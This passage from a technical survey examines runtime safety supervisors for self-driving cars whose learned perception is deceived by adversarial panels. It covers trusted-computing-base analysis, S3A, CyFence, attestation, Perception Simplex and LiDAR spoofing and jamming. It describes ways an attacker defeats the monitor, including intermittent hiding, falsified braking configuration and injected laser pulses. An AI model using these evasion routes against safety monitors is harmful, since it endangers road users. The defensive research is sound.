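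The hardware unit detects more kinds of failure, but its information is less detailed. Suppose a traffic engineer has specified four seconds of yellow and two of all-red at a wide intersection. The software kernel has these settings and can reject a change that comes after five seconds. The hardware unit applies one minimum of 2.6 seconds to every intersection in the country, so it accepts the change. Ammann recommended using both. A car could likewise have both a supervisor that compares its speed with the distance to an obstacle and a simpler check at the brakes that confirms the car is slowing when it should.

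### A test for membership

A designer can find the trusted computing base by checking, for each part, whether the safety property could fail if that part alone misbehaved. The designer must assume the part does the worst it physically can, because an attacker will aim for more damage than a random fault would cause.

In the example of the car and the truck, the test must be run with the patterned panel in place. Without the panel, the camera network would detect the truck and the planner would stop the car. A failed supervisor would then cause no crash, and we would wrongly conclude that it does not need to be trusted. The test must allow worst-case outputs from the learned layer throughout, while the other components malfunction one at a time.

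| Part | The worst it could do | Could the car hit the truck? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Report an empty road | No, the supervisor brakes |
| Planner | Request full throttle | No, if the supervisor's command overrides it |
| Supervisor code | Never intervene | Yes |
| Supervisor's LiDAR | Report an empty road | Yes |
| Clock | Make an old scan look current | Yes |
| Fallback controller | Request too little braking | Yes |
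| Command path | Drop or replace the brake command | Yes |
| Brakes | Fail to slow the car | Yes |
| Configuration | Overstate how hard the car can brake | Yes |
| Updates | Install a different supervisor | Yes |

Eight of the ten parts belong to the trusted computing base. Someone who says "we assume the attacker cannot touch the supervisor" is probably thinking of the supervisor code and the fallback controller. The assumption also implicitly covers the other six parts, and different companies may well have made them.

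The clock must be trusted too. If a clock fault lets a one-second-old scan pass as current, the truck is 15 metres closer than the supervisor calculates, which is the car's entire braking distance.

An attacker could do similar damage by changing one number in the configuration, which would leave the supervisor's code intact and any proof about the code valid. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. The attacker changes the configured braking rate from 5 to 7.5. The supervisor now calculates a braking distance of 15 metres and waits until the truck is that close before braking. The car hits the truck at about 8.7 metres per second, or 31 kilometres an hour.

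The command path is a weak point in many vehicles. Most cars connect their control units with a CAN bus, a shared internal network with no built-in protection against forged messages. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) reviews attacks in which people with access to this bus controlled a car's steering, brakes or acceleration. Many industrial devices also accept commands without checking who sent them, so an attacker can cause harm without compromising the supervisory software.

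If the manufacturer can replace the supervisor's software remotely, the trusted base extends beyond the car to the manufacturer's signing key and the server that builds the software. Anyone who steals the key or takes over the server can also replace the supervisor's software.

The test considers one part at a time, so it can miss attacks that deceive several parts at once. Suppose the supervisor has two LiDARs and brakes if either detects an obstacle. A failure in one LiDAR cannot hide the truck, so the test puts both outside the base. This is reasonable for random faults, and it is why engineers add spare parts. But an attacker who can deceive one LiDAR can probably deceive an identical one. The test should therefore treat parts that share a weakness as one part.

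The two "No" entries are also correct only if the camera network and the planner can do nothing worse than produce bad outputs. But Nagaraja and colleagues describe an attack in which a specially made image exploits a bug in the image decoder and lets the attacker run code on the computer. If the supervisor runs on the same computer, the attacker may be able to switch it off. The trusted computing base would then include the image decoder and most of the other software on that computer. The designer has to isolate the supervisor to keep this software out of the trusted computing base.

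### S3A: a supervisor on separate hardware

Early Simplex systems ran the monitor, the fallback controller and the unverified controller as programs on one computer. Their safety therefore depended on the operating system. A later version, System-Level Simplex, moved the monitor and the fallback controller to a separate chip. Its designers wanted protection from bugs. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, used the same separation against an attacker who has full administrator rights on the main computer. (S3A stands for Secure System Simplex Architecture.)

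Mohan and colleagues had in mind Stuxnet, a computer worm that had infiltrated a Siemens industrial control system and reprogrammed the controllers that set the speed of electric motors. In one sequence, it raised a motor's drive frequency to 1,410 hertz and then dropped it to 2, although the normal range was 807 to 1,210. It also hid the changes from the operators. The researchers assumed that such malware had already taken over the controller and asked whether the physical equipment could still be safe.

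#### The prototype

The test machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on a cart and falls over unless a motor keeps moving the cart. The safety property was that the rod must not fall and the cart must stay near the centre of its track. An ordinary Linux computer ran the main controller, which updated the motor command 50 times a second. The monitor and a simpler safety controller ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular job.

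The wiring provided most of the protection. The sensors and the motor were connected to the FPGA, not to the computer, so the computer had to read the rod's position through the FPGA and leave its motor command in the FPGA's memory. The FPGA then sent the motor either that command or the one from the safety controller. An attacker with administrator rights could send any command, but could not reach the motor any other way or alter the sensor readings before the monitor received them. This meets the requirement that the monitor always be invoked, in the same way as Rushby's corridors.

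The pendulum came with an interface designed for a desktop computer, so the team added an Arduino board to relay the sensor readings and motor commands to the FPGA. The Arduino also meets the membership test for the trusted computing base, because the rod could fall if the Arduino altered a reading or a command, even with the FPGA working correctly.

#### Detection by timing

S3A also monitors how long the main controller takes to run. A simple control program does nearly the same work each time, so its running time hardly varies, and any code an attacker adds takes extra time. The computer sends the FPGA a short message when the control task starts and another when it ends. It sends further messages while it is idle, so that malware cannot avoid detection just by running between tasks. If a message comes too early or too late, the FPGA switches control of the motor to the safety controller.

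The control task normally took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. The FPGA accepted anything from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds to allow for delays on the connection. Mohan and colleagues simulated malware by adding a loop of arithmetic to the controller, and even one pass through the loop pushed the running time out of its normal range.

The paper's abstract reports that S3A can "detect an intrusion within 0.6 µs". According to the results, however, 0.6 µs is the size of the change in running time that the monitor can catch, and detection takes up to 5.7 µs. Even the 0.6 µs figure slightly overstates the monitor's sensitivity, since a run that would normally take 4.8 µs could take 0.9 µs longer and still finish within the accepted window.

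For comparison, the team switched off the timing check and sent the motor the voltage that would topple the rod fastest. Using only the position of the rod and cart, the monitor took 100 milliseconds to detect the attack. The timing check was more than 17,000 times as fast. Even if an attacker imitated the normal timing exactly, the monitor would still take over once the rod began to lean too far.

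S3A's physical separation carries over to a car, but its timing check would be much less useful for perception. An adversarial panel changes the image, not the software, so the network runs the same code even when its output is wrong. The running time of perception software also varies far more than that of a pendulum controller. Even for the pendulum, the team had to disable interrupts, reserve a processor core for the control task and switch off the neighbouring core.

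#### The stated assumptions

Mohan and colleagues state that their design requires the FPGA's logic to be correct and accessible only to authorised engineers. The control tasks must run at regular intervals with known running times. Updates must be rare, and trusted engineers must install them in person.

The assumption about updates suits a power plant better than a modern car, which may receive software over the air. Mohan and colleagues partly address this by arguing that manufacturers mostly want to improve the main controller, whereas the FPGA only has to keep the machine safe and can remain unchanged for years. They suggest that a finished product could use a chip that can't be reconfigured. That would remove updates from the trusted computing base, but fixing a mistake in the supervisor would then require replacing the chip.

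Any supervisor protects only against dangers that its designers anticipated. Stuxnet, for example, damaged motors by alternating between very high and very low speeds. If the monitor in S3A had no rule against that pattern, it would not block those commands.

### Isolation inside one processor

A separate chip adds cost, and many processors already have a form of isolation built in. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses ARM TrustZone, which divides a processor into a secure and a non-secure state in hardware. Code in the non-secure state cannot read or write the secure state's memory, and can enter the secure state only through approved functions. Designers can also reserve particular devices, such as a sensor input, for the secure state.

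CyFence's example is an anti-lock braking system. The attacker can run code in the brake controller and change its parameters, its target value or its output. Secure boot, which checks software when the machine starts, does not prevent this, because an attacker can exploit a memory bug after the check. CyFence therefore puts three small programs in the secure state. The first receives the sensor inputs before the controller does and stores the correct parameters. The second compares the controller's output with the prediction of a mathematical model of the brakes. The third takes over when the output and the prediction differ too much. The comparison detects large deviations quickly but takes longer to detect small ones.

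Longari and colleagues advise against moving the whole brake controller into the secure state, because the secure part would become larger and harder to verify, especially if the controller used machine learning. A controller also needs occasional updates, and any procedure that can write to secure memory gives attackers a new way in.

A processor with TrustZone needs no extra chip, but it separates trusted and untrusted programs less strongly than S3A does, because the programs share the same silicon and power supply. The processor's isolation hardware is also part of the trusted computing base, and a flaw in it could expose everything in the secure state.

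Longari and colleagues also assume that the sensor data CyFence receives from other parts of the car over the CAN bus is genuine, and they leave network security to other defences. CyFence can catch a controller that responds wrongly to the measured wheel speed, but it does not protect against a false wheel speed.

### What attestation adds

Isolation keeps the learned layer away from the supervisor, but it does not show that the right supervisor is installed. Remote attestation checks this. A protected component in the machine, often a chip called a Trusted Platform Module, records a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it. A remote verifier compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If someone has replaced the supervisor through a malicious update, the fingerprints differ.

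The evidence has to come from a component that the attacker cannot alter, since replaced software could send the old fingerprint. It also has to be recent. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer to turn a traffic light green. Before the computer grants the request, it needs evidence that nobody has tampered with its own software. The evidence must be valid, meaning that the fingerprint is correct, and fresh enough to describe the computer's present condition. The decision must also be timely, meaning that it comes before the vehicle reaches the light.

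The time available depends on the vehicle. At distance *d* and speed *v*, the computer has at most

*D* = *d*/*v*

seconds to decide. Nikou and colleagues used the same *D* as the maximum age of the evidence. A vehicle that is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second leaves four seconds. If the last fingerprint is 3.9 seconds old when the request arrives and the decision takes 0.2 seconds, the evidence is 4.1 seconds old by then, and the computer refuses. Nobody has tampered with anything. An ordinary yes-or-no check would have granted the request because the last fingerprint was correct, even though the software could have changed since.

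The study combined a driving simulator with a real vehicle unit and a real roadside computer. A model that ignored the behaviour of the security hardware allowed the request at every combination of distance, speed and evidence age. With the measured behaviour included, a quarter of those combinations failed, always because the evidence was too old rather than because decisions were slow. The easiest remedy is to collect evidence more often, which needs only a change of settings.

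Refusing a vehicle's request at a traffic light is safe because the vehicle only loses its priority. But a supervisor in a moving car should not have to wait for attestation before braking, even if its own fingerprint is ten seconds old. Attestation is more useful for deciding whether the car may start a journey or whether the learned layer may continue to drive.

### False data in an intact component

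A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show whether the program's inputs are true. Nikou and colleagues assume that the evidence source is sound and that reports of the vehicle's physical state are accurate, but attestation does not establish either assumption.

An attacker can exploit the connection between a camera's image sensor and the processor. Many devices use a standard link called MIPI CSI-2 for this connection. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that the standard version neither encrypts the pixels nor checks where they come from. Shops sell adapters that convert HDMI video to this format, so an attacker who can open the device can connect a laptop in place of the camera. The processor will accept the laptop's video as its own camera's. If the device signs its recordings to prove that they are genuine, it will sign the fake video too.

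Nagaraja and colleagues include a similar attack on their robot. The attacker inserts a small hardware device between the camera and the onboard computer and changes the frames as they pass. This requires physical access but no software privileges, and it bypasses every integrity check in the software. Attestation would still pass because all the programs are intact.

In some vehicles, the attacker may not need to touch the camera. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) examines cameras that send their video over the car's internal network. An attacker with access to that network can paste a stop sign or a red light into the video on its way to the driver-assistance system, which then stops the car. This is easier than placing equipment along the car's route. It can still fail if the attacker misjudges the width of the video frame, because the pasted sign is then too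 distorted for the system to recognise.

In the example of the car and the truck, none of these camera attacks would defeat the supervisor, which does not use the camera. A laptop in place of the camera can only hide the truck from the learned layer, as the panel already does. The same attack on the LiDAR's cable would be far more serious, because it would make the supervisor calculate that the road is clear. How much protection a cable needs therefore depends on whether the supervisor uses its data.

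Encryption and signatures can protect the data sent over the cable. If the LiDAR signs each scan before sending it, the supervisor can reject scans forged or altered on the way. The trusted computing base then includes the LiDAR and its secret key, but no longer the cable. An attacker could still cut the cable, so the supervisor would have to treat missing scans as a reason to brake.

A signature proves only that the LiDAR produced the scan. If an attacker sends false laser pulses into the sensor, the LiDAR will measure them, sign the result and deliver it on time. The supervisor then receives a false distance even though every component is intact and every message is authentic. A theorem limits what any supervisor can guarantee once enough of its measurements are false.

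## How a trusted supervisor prevents a collision when perception is deceived

A supervisor can keep the car from hitting the truck as long as its own measurements are correct, even though the panel has deceived the camera network. It has to start braking early enough and find the truck without the network's help. Engineers solved the timing problem for factory and aircraft controllers decades ago. The solution for finding the truck is more recent and works only under narrower conditions.

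### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade factory software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a better production process because the last attempt to change its control code had shut the line down. Running several copies of the program and taking a majority vote would not have helped, because a new version running on a minority of the copies would be outvoted, and one running on a majority would win even if it had a bug.

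Simplex keeps a second, simpler program that performs worse but reliably meets the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this program to an airliner's oxygen mask, which is much less comfortable than a pressurised cabin but also keeps passengers alive.

Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using the example of sorting a list. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one with a proof of correctness. The engineer lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any. A simple program then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that a person sorting by hand could even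 replace the fast program.

A throttle command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is the right command. But the supervisor can check whether the machine would still be safe after carrying it out. In each control cycle:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the state of the machine and calculates where the command could take it.
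3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from there, the switching rule lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the verified fallback takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is complex and was new when the aircraft was introduced. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

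### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

A supervisor cannot wait until the safety property is about to fail. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. In the standard terms, given in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints now, and recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, can satisfy them from then on. The car's state is admissible but not recoverable.

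For a car approaching a stationary truck, the boundary is the car's stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* is its braking deceleration. For the car in the example, this is 15 metres.

The supervisor checks the state only at intervals, so it has to brake before the car reaches the boundary of the recoverable region. Designers commonly shrink that region by the most the state could change before the next check. If the supervisor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. If the planner accelerates the car at 3 metres per second squared during that time, the car then needs about 15.6 metres to stop. The supervisor must therefore intervene when the truck is still about 17.1 metres away.

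This margin allows for the worst command the planner could send, so it covers a planner controlled by an attacker as well as one with a bug.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which the supervised controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic collision avoidance system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without detecting that the pilot was unconscious.

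The recoverable region also determines how freely the learned layer can act. Engineers can usually prove recoverability for only part of the true region, so the supervisor has to intervene at the edge of that part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) loosens this restriction for mobile robots by recalculating the region as conditions change and choosing between several fallback controllers.

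Researchers now use Simplex to supervise neural networks. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied it to a pendulum and a small rover, running the networks and the supervisor on the same chip but isolated from each other. They treat the networks as untrustworthy by definition and list protection from adversarial attacks among the benefits. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the last line of defence for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

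According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), however, the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the monitor and fallback run correctly in every control cycle. The monitor also has to know the state of the machine. A sensor can measure the angle of a pendulum directly, but a car first has to pick the truck out of its sensor data. If the supervisor relied on the camera network for this, the panel would deceive the supervisor too.

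### How the LiDAR detector finds an obstacle

Perception Simplex solves this problem by giving the supervisor its own obstacle detector. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues worked out which obstacles an existing LiDAR program, Depth Clustering, is certain to detect. They then built Perception Simplex around that program and published the journal version in 2024.

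The LiDAR is mounted above the car and has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a different fixed angle. In any one direction, the lowest beam hits the road near the car, and the next ones hit it further away until one reaches an obstacle. The detector calculates the slope between each point and the next:

slope = arctan(|Δ*z*| / |Δ*x*|),

where Δ*z* is the difference in height and Δ*x* the difference in horizontal distance. The slope is 0° between two points on a flat road and 90° between two points on the upright back of a truck. If it changes by more than 10° from one step to the next, the detector concludes that the beam has hit an obstacle.

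The detector cannot miss an upright obstacle that two neighbouring beams hit. The slope is 0° on the road, some value *α* between the last point on the road and the first point on the obstacle, and 90° between the two points on the obstacle. It therefore changes first by *α* and then by 90° − *α*. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the threshold.

Two LiDAR beams are more likely to hit a taller obstacle. Because the beams spread out, a more distant obstacle has to be taller for two of them to hit it. The LiDAR in the Perception Simplex simulations has 32 beams across 41.4°. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams hit the back of a truck about half a metre apart at a distance of 20 metres, and nearly a metre apart at 40 metres. A single beam can be enough to detect an obstacle if the slope from the road to the obstacle is sufficiently steep.

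The exact minimum height rises unevenly with distance, as one beam after another passes over the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line that is never below this jagged curve. It gives the detectability condition: the detector is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*.

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the LiDAR, its mounting and the detector's settings. The condition is stricter than necessary at some distances, but it is simple enough for a regulator to use. If a safety standard specifies the lowest obstacle that a car must avoid, the condition gives the distance at which the car is certain to detect it.

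It applies only under certain physical conditions. Every beam must return a strong enough signal from the first solid surface it hits. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the LiDAR used in the real-world data. Its surface must slope by more than the 10° threshold, so the detector could mistake a gentle ramp for road. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle. In the simulations, the nearest beam hit the road 3.9 metres from the sensor. For closer obstacles, Bansal and colleagues suggest mounting additional LiDARs lower on the car.

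### From a missed obstacle to the brakes

The supervisor compares its own list of LiDAR obstacles with the learned layer's list whenever either one changes. It accepts a report from the learned layer only if the distance is roughly right and the report covers enough of the obstacle's width. The reported distance may be too short, since this only makes the car more cautious, but it may be too long only within a small tolerance, because the planner would otherwise brake too late. An attacker therefore cannot pass this check by making the network report the truck 50 metres farther away than it is.

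If the learned layer has missed an obstacle, the supervisor checks whether the car could hit it. It calculates where the obstacle could be at each moment during the time the car needs to stop, given the obstacle's speed and maximum acceleration. If any of these positions overlaps the car's position on its planned path at the same moment, the supervisor brakes.

The car in the example needs two seconds to stop, and a planned path at constant speed covers 30 metres in that time. The supervisor therefore treats the truck as a collision risk as soon as the LiDAR detects it within 30 metres, and brakes then rather than at the last possible moment.

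### The highest safe speed

The car can stop in time only if it is not travelling too fast when the LiDAR detects the truck. Let *D* be the distance available for stopping, *L* the latency between detection and braking, and *a* the deceleration. The car travels *vL* before it brakes and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so it stops in time if

*vL* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *D*.

Multiplying by 2*a* gives

*v*² + 2*aLv* − 2*aD* ≤ 0.

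The highest safe speed is the positive root of this quadratic:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

For the simulations, Bansal and colleagues assumed an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of the back of a sedan. The LiDAR is certain to detect it at about 21.2 metres. They kept a safety margin of 0.1 metres, which leaves *D* at about 21.1 metres. With *a* = 7.5 metres per second squared and *L* = 0.01 seconds, the highest safe speed is 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres an hour.

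The car in the example is below this limit. It travels 0.15 metres before it brakes and 15 metres while braking, so it stops about 6 metres from the truck.

The latency of 0.01 seconds is too optimistic. When Bansal and colleagues timed their own software, the detector and the decision step together took up to about 0.048 seconds, which lowers the limit to 17.4 metres per second. That latency excludes time spent waiting for data. The truck might come within range just after the LiDAR has finished a scan, and the car would then keep going until the next scan. At ten scans a second, this adds up to a tenth of a second and lowers the limit to 16.7 metres per second in the worst case. At two scans a second, the limit falls to 14.1 metres per second, and the car in the example would be going too fast.

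Weather can lower the highest safe speed further. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth of its clear-air value, and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres in clear air, so haze would cut it to 10 metres. With the original latency, the highest safe speed would then be about 12.1 metres per second. A wet road lowers the limit less, to about 14.5 metres per second at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared in clear air.

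### Tests on recorded data and in simulation

The proof doesn't cover the detector's later steps, so Bansal and colleagues also tested the whole program on recordings from Waymo, a self-driving taxi company. They chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random from 202 and compared the detector's output with the obstacles people had labelled.

| Stage | Labelled obstacles |
|---|---|
| All vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
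| Far enough away for the detector to work | 93,030 |
| Posing a risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Passed the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Flagged as possible misses | 163 |
| Missed, after manual review | 0 |

The reviewers attributed 153 of the 163 flagged cases to faulty labels, usually boxes that were visibly larger than the vehicle or offset from it. In the other ten, the detector had found the vehicle but split it in two.

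This is good evidence that the later steps do not usually discard real obstacles, but the figure of 7,565 makes it look stronger than it is, because the same obstacle is counted again in each frame. For example, the ten split detections were all of one vehicle in consecutive frames. The researchers also judged the disputed cases themselves, and none of the scenes had bad weather. If one of the 163 flags was a real miss, the detector would not be perfect on this data.

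The simulations tested the supervisor as a whole. A car running Apollo approached a stationary vehicle in its lane at one of eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 metres per second, and from one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres. Bansal and colleagues repeated each combination ten times in three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs:

- Apollo drove without a supervisor.
- The car braked from the start, which gave the best possible result for safety.
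- The supervisor was active, but the researchers introduced faults into the list of detections it received from Apollo, so that the obstacle was missing.

Only the third configuration, with 800 runs, tested the supervisor against missed obstacles. Some crashes were unavoidable, since a car that starts 10 metres from an obstacle at 15 metres per second, for example, cannot stop in time. The right baseline for the supervised car is therefore a car that brakes from the start. At starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second, the two cars had identical outcomes. Above that speed, the supervised car crashed more often.

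Bansal and colleagues later ran a smaller test with TransFuser++ in another simulator, CARLA. They recorded the model's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane, so the car drove as if nothing were there. The car crashed in all ten runs without a supervisor and stopped safely in all ten with Perception Simplex.

### Does the guarantee hold against an attacker?

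None of these tests used an adversarial object, because Bansal and colleagues introduced the faults directly. This makes little difference for an attack that keeps the truck hidden, since the supervisor receives the same list whether the network missed the truck because of glare, a software bug or a printed panel.

The proof does not depend on why the learned layer misses the truck. The LiDAR detects the truck at the guaranteed distance if the truck is tall enough. If the learned layer has not reported it and the car is on course to hit it, the supervisor brakes, and the car stops in time if it is below the speed limit. No step requires the learned layer to be right, so the guarantee holds even if white-box access lets an attacker build a panel that fools it every time.

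A safety argument based on probabilities would not have this advantage. If the camera network and the LiDAR detector each independently miss one truck in a thousand, both will miss the same truck one time in a million. An attacker whose panel always fools the camera raises that rate to one in a thousand without attacking the LiDAR.

The attacker could also look for an object that both detectors miss. Bansal and colleagues argue that combining the detectors should resist such attacks, because the two fail in different ways. The panel supports this argument, since its colours do not change the truck's height or slope. But an attacker can learn from the detectability condition what the LiDAR detector may miss, such as a low block or a gently sloping ramp. The attacker would then need a different obstacle, because repainting the truck would not be enough. A car might survive hitting a low object,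 but the guarantee does not cover that collision.

#### An obstacle that comes and goes

The proof assumes that the obstacle stays missing from the learned layer's list until the car has stopped. But the supervisor releases the brakes once the learned layer reports the obstacle, as in the deer example. An attacker might exploit this with a panel that hides the truck only part of the time.

If the supervisor brakes for only half of the approach, in short bursts, the average deceleration falls to 3.75 metres per second squared. The car then needs 30 metres to stop and hits the truck, unless the planner also brakes. If the supervisor and planner use the same list of tracked objects, the planner should react whenever the truck is on it. If the supervisor uses detections from before the tracking stage, a brief detection could release the brakes without producing a track. A supervisor that kept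 braking until the car had stopped would prevent this attack but also turn some false alarms into complete stops.

#### An obstacle with the wrong label

Perception Simplex checks whether the learned layer has reported an obstacle, but not whether it has labeled the obstacle correctly. An attacker could try to make the network label a truck as something harmless, such as a cloud of steam. If the truck stays on the list of reported obstacles but the planner ignores it because of its label, the supervisor does not intervene.

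A related failure occurred without an attacker in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A test vehicle's perception system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person, who died in the crash. In such a case, Perception Simplex would help only if the pedestrian was also missing from the list that the supervisor checks.

The guarantee also excludes attacks on the planner, for the same reason. Of the white-box attacks on the learned layer, it covers only those that hide obstacles.

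#### Speed, movement and honest measurements

The speed limit has to be part of the supervisor. Otherwise, an attacker who can make the network misread a speed sign could make the car approach the truck at 25 metres per second. If the supervisor began to brake at the guaranteed distance, the car would still hit it at about 17.7 metres per second. The Perception Simplex design includes such a limit, but the researchers switched it off in the simulations to see what happened above it.

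The guarantee also covers only stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road wearing one of the patterned T-shirts that hide people from detectors. The supervisor may still brake in time, and braking reduces the speed of any impact, but Bansal and colleagues have not proved that the car will stop. An oncoming vehicle is even harder to avoid, because at 15 metres per second it travels 30 metres in the two seconds the car needs to stop, which is more than the LiDAR's guaranteed detection range.

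Finally, every step of the proof relies on the LiDAR's measurements. Bansal and colleagues exclude objects with extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces and attacks that send false signals into the LiDAR. If the attacker can hide the truck from the LiDAR in either way, the truck is missing from both lists and the supervisor does not brake for it.

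## What changes when the attacker can corrupt the supervisor's measurements

An attacker needs to hide the truck from the supervisor's LiDAR for only part of the approach. While the panel keeps deceiving the camera network, a second attack could hide the truck from the LiDAR until the car is about 10.5 metres away, half the stopping distance in the supervisor's calculation. The highest safe speed would then fall from 17.7 to about 12.5 metres per second.

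The car is travelling at 15 metres per second, which the supervisor allows because its speed limit assumes a working LiDAR. When the truck appears, the supervisor brakes as designed. The car covers 0.15 metres before the brakes act, which leaves about 10.4 metres, so it hits the truck at

√(15² − 2 × 7.5 × 10.4) ≈ 8.3 metres per second,

or 30 kilometres an hour. Nobody has altered the supervisor's code, its settings or the brakes.

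A false distance can do the same damage as a missing obstacle. At this speed, the supervisor treats the truck as a collision risk once the measured distance is within 30 metres. If an attacker adds 19.5 metres to that measurement, the supervisor again starts to brake only 10.5 metres from the truck.

### False measurements on real roads

A LiDAR calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. Its receiver also picks up pulses of the same wavelength from other lasers. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for LiDAR attacks, covers two ways to exploit this from the roadside. Injection adds points that look like an object, and removal hides a real one. Neither attack requires access to the parameters of the car's neural networks.

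*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on moving vehicles of attacks that hide real objects from LiDAR and attacks that add fake ones. At 60 kilometres an hour, one removal attack hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR-based detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the paper gives as the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time. In a separate test, a small vehicle running the open-source driving system Autoware failed to detect an inflatable mock car and drove into it. The vehicle also stopped for a wall that existed only in the LiDAR data.

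The vehicle hit the mock car at 5 kilometres an hour, a speed the team chose to avoid damage. In the tests at 60 kilometres an hour, a person drove and the pedestrian stood beside the lane. Sato and colleagues have therefore shown concealment at road speed and a collision at walking pace, but not a collision at road speed. They found no sign that the attack weakened at higher speeds.

In the collision test, Autoware's detector grouped nearby laser points into objects without a neural network. A simple detector that engineers can verify is no better protected than a learned one if the truck's points are missing from the data.

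This removal attack works like jamming, flooding the receiver with pulses so that the LiDAR reports nearly random points in place of the object. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), these points contain no structure from which software could recover the original scene. To prevent a crash, however, a supervisor only has to recognise that the data are useless and slow down. Sato and colleagues expect the random pattern to be easy to recognise, but did not test this.

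Attackers can also corrupt LiDAR measurements without using a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that ordinary mirrors can hide objects or create phantom ones. A mirror redirects the LiDAR's own pulse, so the sensor correctly times a pulse that has taken an indirect path. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software that removes the phantom points. Removing points helps against false obstacles but cannot restore an object that a mirror has hidden.

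Other sensors have similar weaknesses. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes unpowered tags that change how radar waves reflect. The tags can make a car's radar miss a real obstacle or detect one that does not exist, with success rates above 90%.

Stereo cameras estimate distance by matching points between two images taken from slightly different positions. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) found that simple repeating patterns can disrupt this matching. With one commercial camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They worked against both conventional matching algorithms and neural networks. If the supervisor used a stereo camera, a single printed panel might deceive both the supervisor and the camera network.

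### What false detections do to a braking controller

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, studied what happens after such an attack succeeds. They simulated two common controllers that follow simple rules. One applied emergency braking when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and the other was a cruise control that kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. Both got their obstacle data from a LiDAR detector and a tracker.

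The experiments introduced errors by deleting, adding or moving objects in the detector's output, without simulating lasers or mirrors. The results therefore measure the harm that such errors cause, not how easily an attacker could produce them.

When perception errors hid the vehicle ahead from the controller for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision, compared with none without the errors. The controller treated the returning vehicle as a new one and restarted its assessment, so it braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A controller that kept predicting the undetected vehicle's position could avoid some of this delay.

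Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs but caused no collisions. Most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%.

That rule also delays braking for real obstacles. At ten scans a second, the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. In the example of the car and the truck, this delay would lower the highest safe speed from 17.7 to 16.3 metres per second.

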